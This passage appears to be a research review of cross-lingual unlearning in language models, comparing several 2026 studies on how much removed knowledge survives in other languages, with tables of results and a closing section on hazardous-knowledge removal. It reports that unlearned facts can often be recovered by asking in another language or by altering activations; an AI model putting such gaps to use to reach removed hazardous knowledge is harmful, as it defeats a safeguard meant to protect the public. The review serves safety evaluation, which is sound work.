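Most of the increase in gibberish appeared with three languages. Using all six languages did almost the same amount of damage to other facts as using English alone (0.130 against 0.129), and using the best three did less (0.105). The best reason to use fewer languages may therefore be the cost of translation.

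The researchers' method, COVER, chooses the languages before unlearning begins. It runs harmless questions through the model in each language and compares the resulting activations. If an English question has a similarity of 0.80 to its Swahili translation and 0.70 to the most similar other question in Swahili, the margin is 0.10. A larger margin suggests that unlearning in English will carry over better to Swahili. For each language left out, COVER takes the largest average margin for any chosen language. It then scores the whole set using weights learned from 180 earlier unlearning results.

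In a group that included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, the worst choice of three languages left about twice as much access to the removed knowledge as the best. On two new sets of facts, COVER reduced the access left in the other three languages by a relative 7.8% to 27.3%, compared with the average of all 20 possible choices. In absolute terms, access fell from 37–50% to 27–45%, so a good deal of the knowledge was still available.

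For two of the three models, COVER chose the same languages as a simpler version without learned weights. For Llama, reusing the best set of languages from an earlier removal did better than COVER on one group of facts and equally well on the other. The gains were also smaller on real news documents with human translations. They were 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the test began at the start of a document, and lower when it began further in.

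### Removal that stays mostly in one language

An earlier study, *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, January 2026), found even less transfer. The researchers taught Aya Expanse 8B about the TOFU authors in ten languages, then removed its knowledge of two of those authors in one language at a time. They conclude that unlearning is mostly language-specific, but their figures depend heavily on the method.

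| Average probability of the correct answer | English | Nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gradient difference in English | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| NPO in English | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Model that never learned about the two authors | 0.09 | 0.12 |

By Skow and colleagues' measure, these methods left about 48%, 37% and 83% of the access to the removed knowledge in the other languages. NPO's effect looks the most confined to English, but NPO also left 18% of the access in English, so weaker unlearning explains some of that apparent confinement.

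Removal carried over better between languages with similar grammar. The correlation with grammatical distance was 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method, so grammar accounts for at most about 16% of the variation.

The results for stereotypes were different. The researchers trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions that invited a stereotype about a nationality, and stereotyped answers became rarer in all ten languages. The model may have learned a general habit of choosing "Unknown", which transfers between languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact. Without a penalty to prevent it, the model gave neutral answers even to unrelated questions.

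### Script, family and pretraining coverage

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) varied the languages of learning and unlearning separately in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one language, then trained it in one of five languages to answer questions about certain authors with a version of "I don't know". The table shows the percentage-point change in correct answers to questions asked in the language of learning.

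| Language of learning (score before) | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

The researchers link transfer to a shared script, a shared language family and high coverage in the pretraining data. The evidence is clearest for script. Unlearning in English affected Turkish, which shares English's alphabet but not its language family, far more than Russian, which shares the family but not the alphabet. The evidence for coverage comes mostly from English. Chinese also has high coverage, but unlearning in Chinese had little effect on most of the other languages.

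Before unlearning, the model that learned the facts in Turkish answered only 11% of the English questions correctly, yet unlearning in English removed more than half of its correct answers in Turkish. The model could apparently find a fact from an English question but not express it in English. When the researchers told models to answer in the language in which they had learned the facts, scores rose for every pair of languages, by up to 61 points.

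Unlearning changed the model's late layers most, which suggests that it mainly disrupted how the model expresses facts. The researchers recovered about 50% of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma by altering activations, so unlearning had suppressed much of it without erasing it.

### Near-zero access in every tested language

Shao, Jin and colleagues reported the opposite extreme in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (September 2026). They taught Llama 3.1 8B about real events from after July 2024 in ten languages, then made it unlearn 500 facts in one language at a time. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn the facts in English or Japanese, word overlap with the correct answers fell close to zero in every language. When they did so in Arabic, the overlap averaged 0.221 in the other languages.

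However, the right target is 0.208, the score of a model that never learned the facts. That score is above zero because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. The average for Arabic is close to that level, but it could combine languages in which the facts survived with others in which the model no longer worked.

To measure damage, the researchers paired each removed fact with a similar one the model should keep, such as one about another hurricane from the same season. When the unlearning was done in English, a language model also judged whether the answers were correct.

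| Correct answers | Removed facts, English | Removed facts, other nine languages | Similar facts, English | Similar facts, other nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.4% | 76.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Gradient difference | 1.1% | 1.7% | 49.2% | 26.1% |
| NPO | 3.8% | 3.8% | 76.9% | 59.6% |
| Model that never learned the removed facts | 16.7% | 13.0% | 82.6% | 77.4% |

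Gradient ascent transferred perfectly because it also destroyed similar facts. NPO transferred just as evenly with far less damage, so transfer does not require severely damaging the model. But with NPO, the model still lost almost a quarter of its correct answers about similar facts in the other languages.

Shao and colleagues also found that no method they tested could remove a fact in one language and leave it available in the others. Even in the best case, the overlap score in the other languages fell from 0.81 to 0.18.

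### Why the results differ

Removing knowledge with NPO in English left most of the access in other languages in Farashah and colleagues' study and almost none in Shao and colleagues'. Much of the disagreement comes from how far each study took the removal. Farashah and colleagues stopped while the English answers were still more probable than in their reference model, whereas Shao and colleagues went well past the level of theirs. Shao and colleagues also removed 500 facts, compared with 40 questions and answers about two authors in the other study. They scored written answers instead of probabilities, and a model can stop giving an answer that still has a fairly high probability.

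Facts also appear to be much harder to remove when a model has learned them separately in several languages. When Skow and colleagues taught a model facts in one language and removed them in the same language with SimNPO, the model kept about 18% of its access to them in other languages. When they taught the facts in six languages and unlearned them in one, an average of 72% to 88% of the access remained in the other five, depending on the model and the group of languages.

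English was usually the most effective single language for unlearning, but Japanese was unreliable. In the one group of Skow and colleagues' experiments that included it, Japanese was the worst choice for all three models, leaving 91% to 94% of the access to the knowledge in other languages. Japanese worked in the other study probably more because of the damage done by gradient ascent than because of any property of the language.

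*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that most methods fail to remove facts outside the language of unlearning. But most of those methods did not pass the study's test for forgetting even when both unlearning and testing were in English, so their results can't show much about whether unlearning carries over to other languages. Lizzo and Heck's own method, which removes a small set of directions from the model's weights, passed in English and for some pairs of languages. Unlearning in several languages at once improved the results in every language left out of the unlearning.

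### What the studies removed

| Study | What the researchers removed | How the model had learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Skow and colleagues | Invented authors, short novels, biographies, news documents | Fine-tuning |
| Farashah and colleagues | Invented authors | Fine-tuning in ten languages |
| Farashah and colleagues | Stereotypes about nationalities | Pretraining |
| Xiang and colleagues | Invented authors | Fine-tuning, mainly in one language |
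| Shao and colleagues | Real events after July 2024 | Fine-tuning in ten languages |
| Lizzo and Heck | Invented authors | Fine-tuning |

None of these five studies removed hazardous knowledge, so their percentages don't predict how much a model would still reveal about dangerous pathogens, for example. Such knowledge comes from many documents in the pretraining data, and a model may be able to work out a missing step from what remains. Xiang and colleagues caution that unlearning may affect knowledge from pretraining differently from facts added afterwards.

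RMU has the closest link to safety, because its developers introduced it together with a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It transferred worst of the three methods in the 174-language benchmark when both the question and the answer changed language. That result concerns facts about invented authors, and RMU might do better or worse on a whole field of knowledge. But scientific material exists in many languages, so removing it resembles the harder case, where a model has learned the same facts in several languages. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge with English examples can't rely on an English test to show that it is gone.
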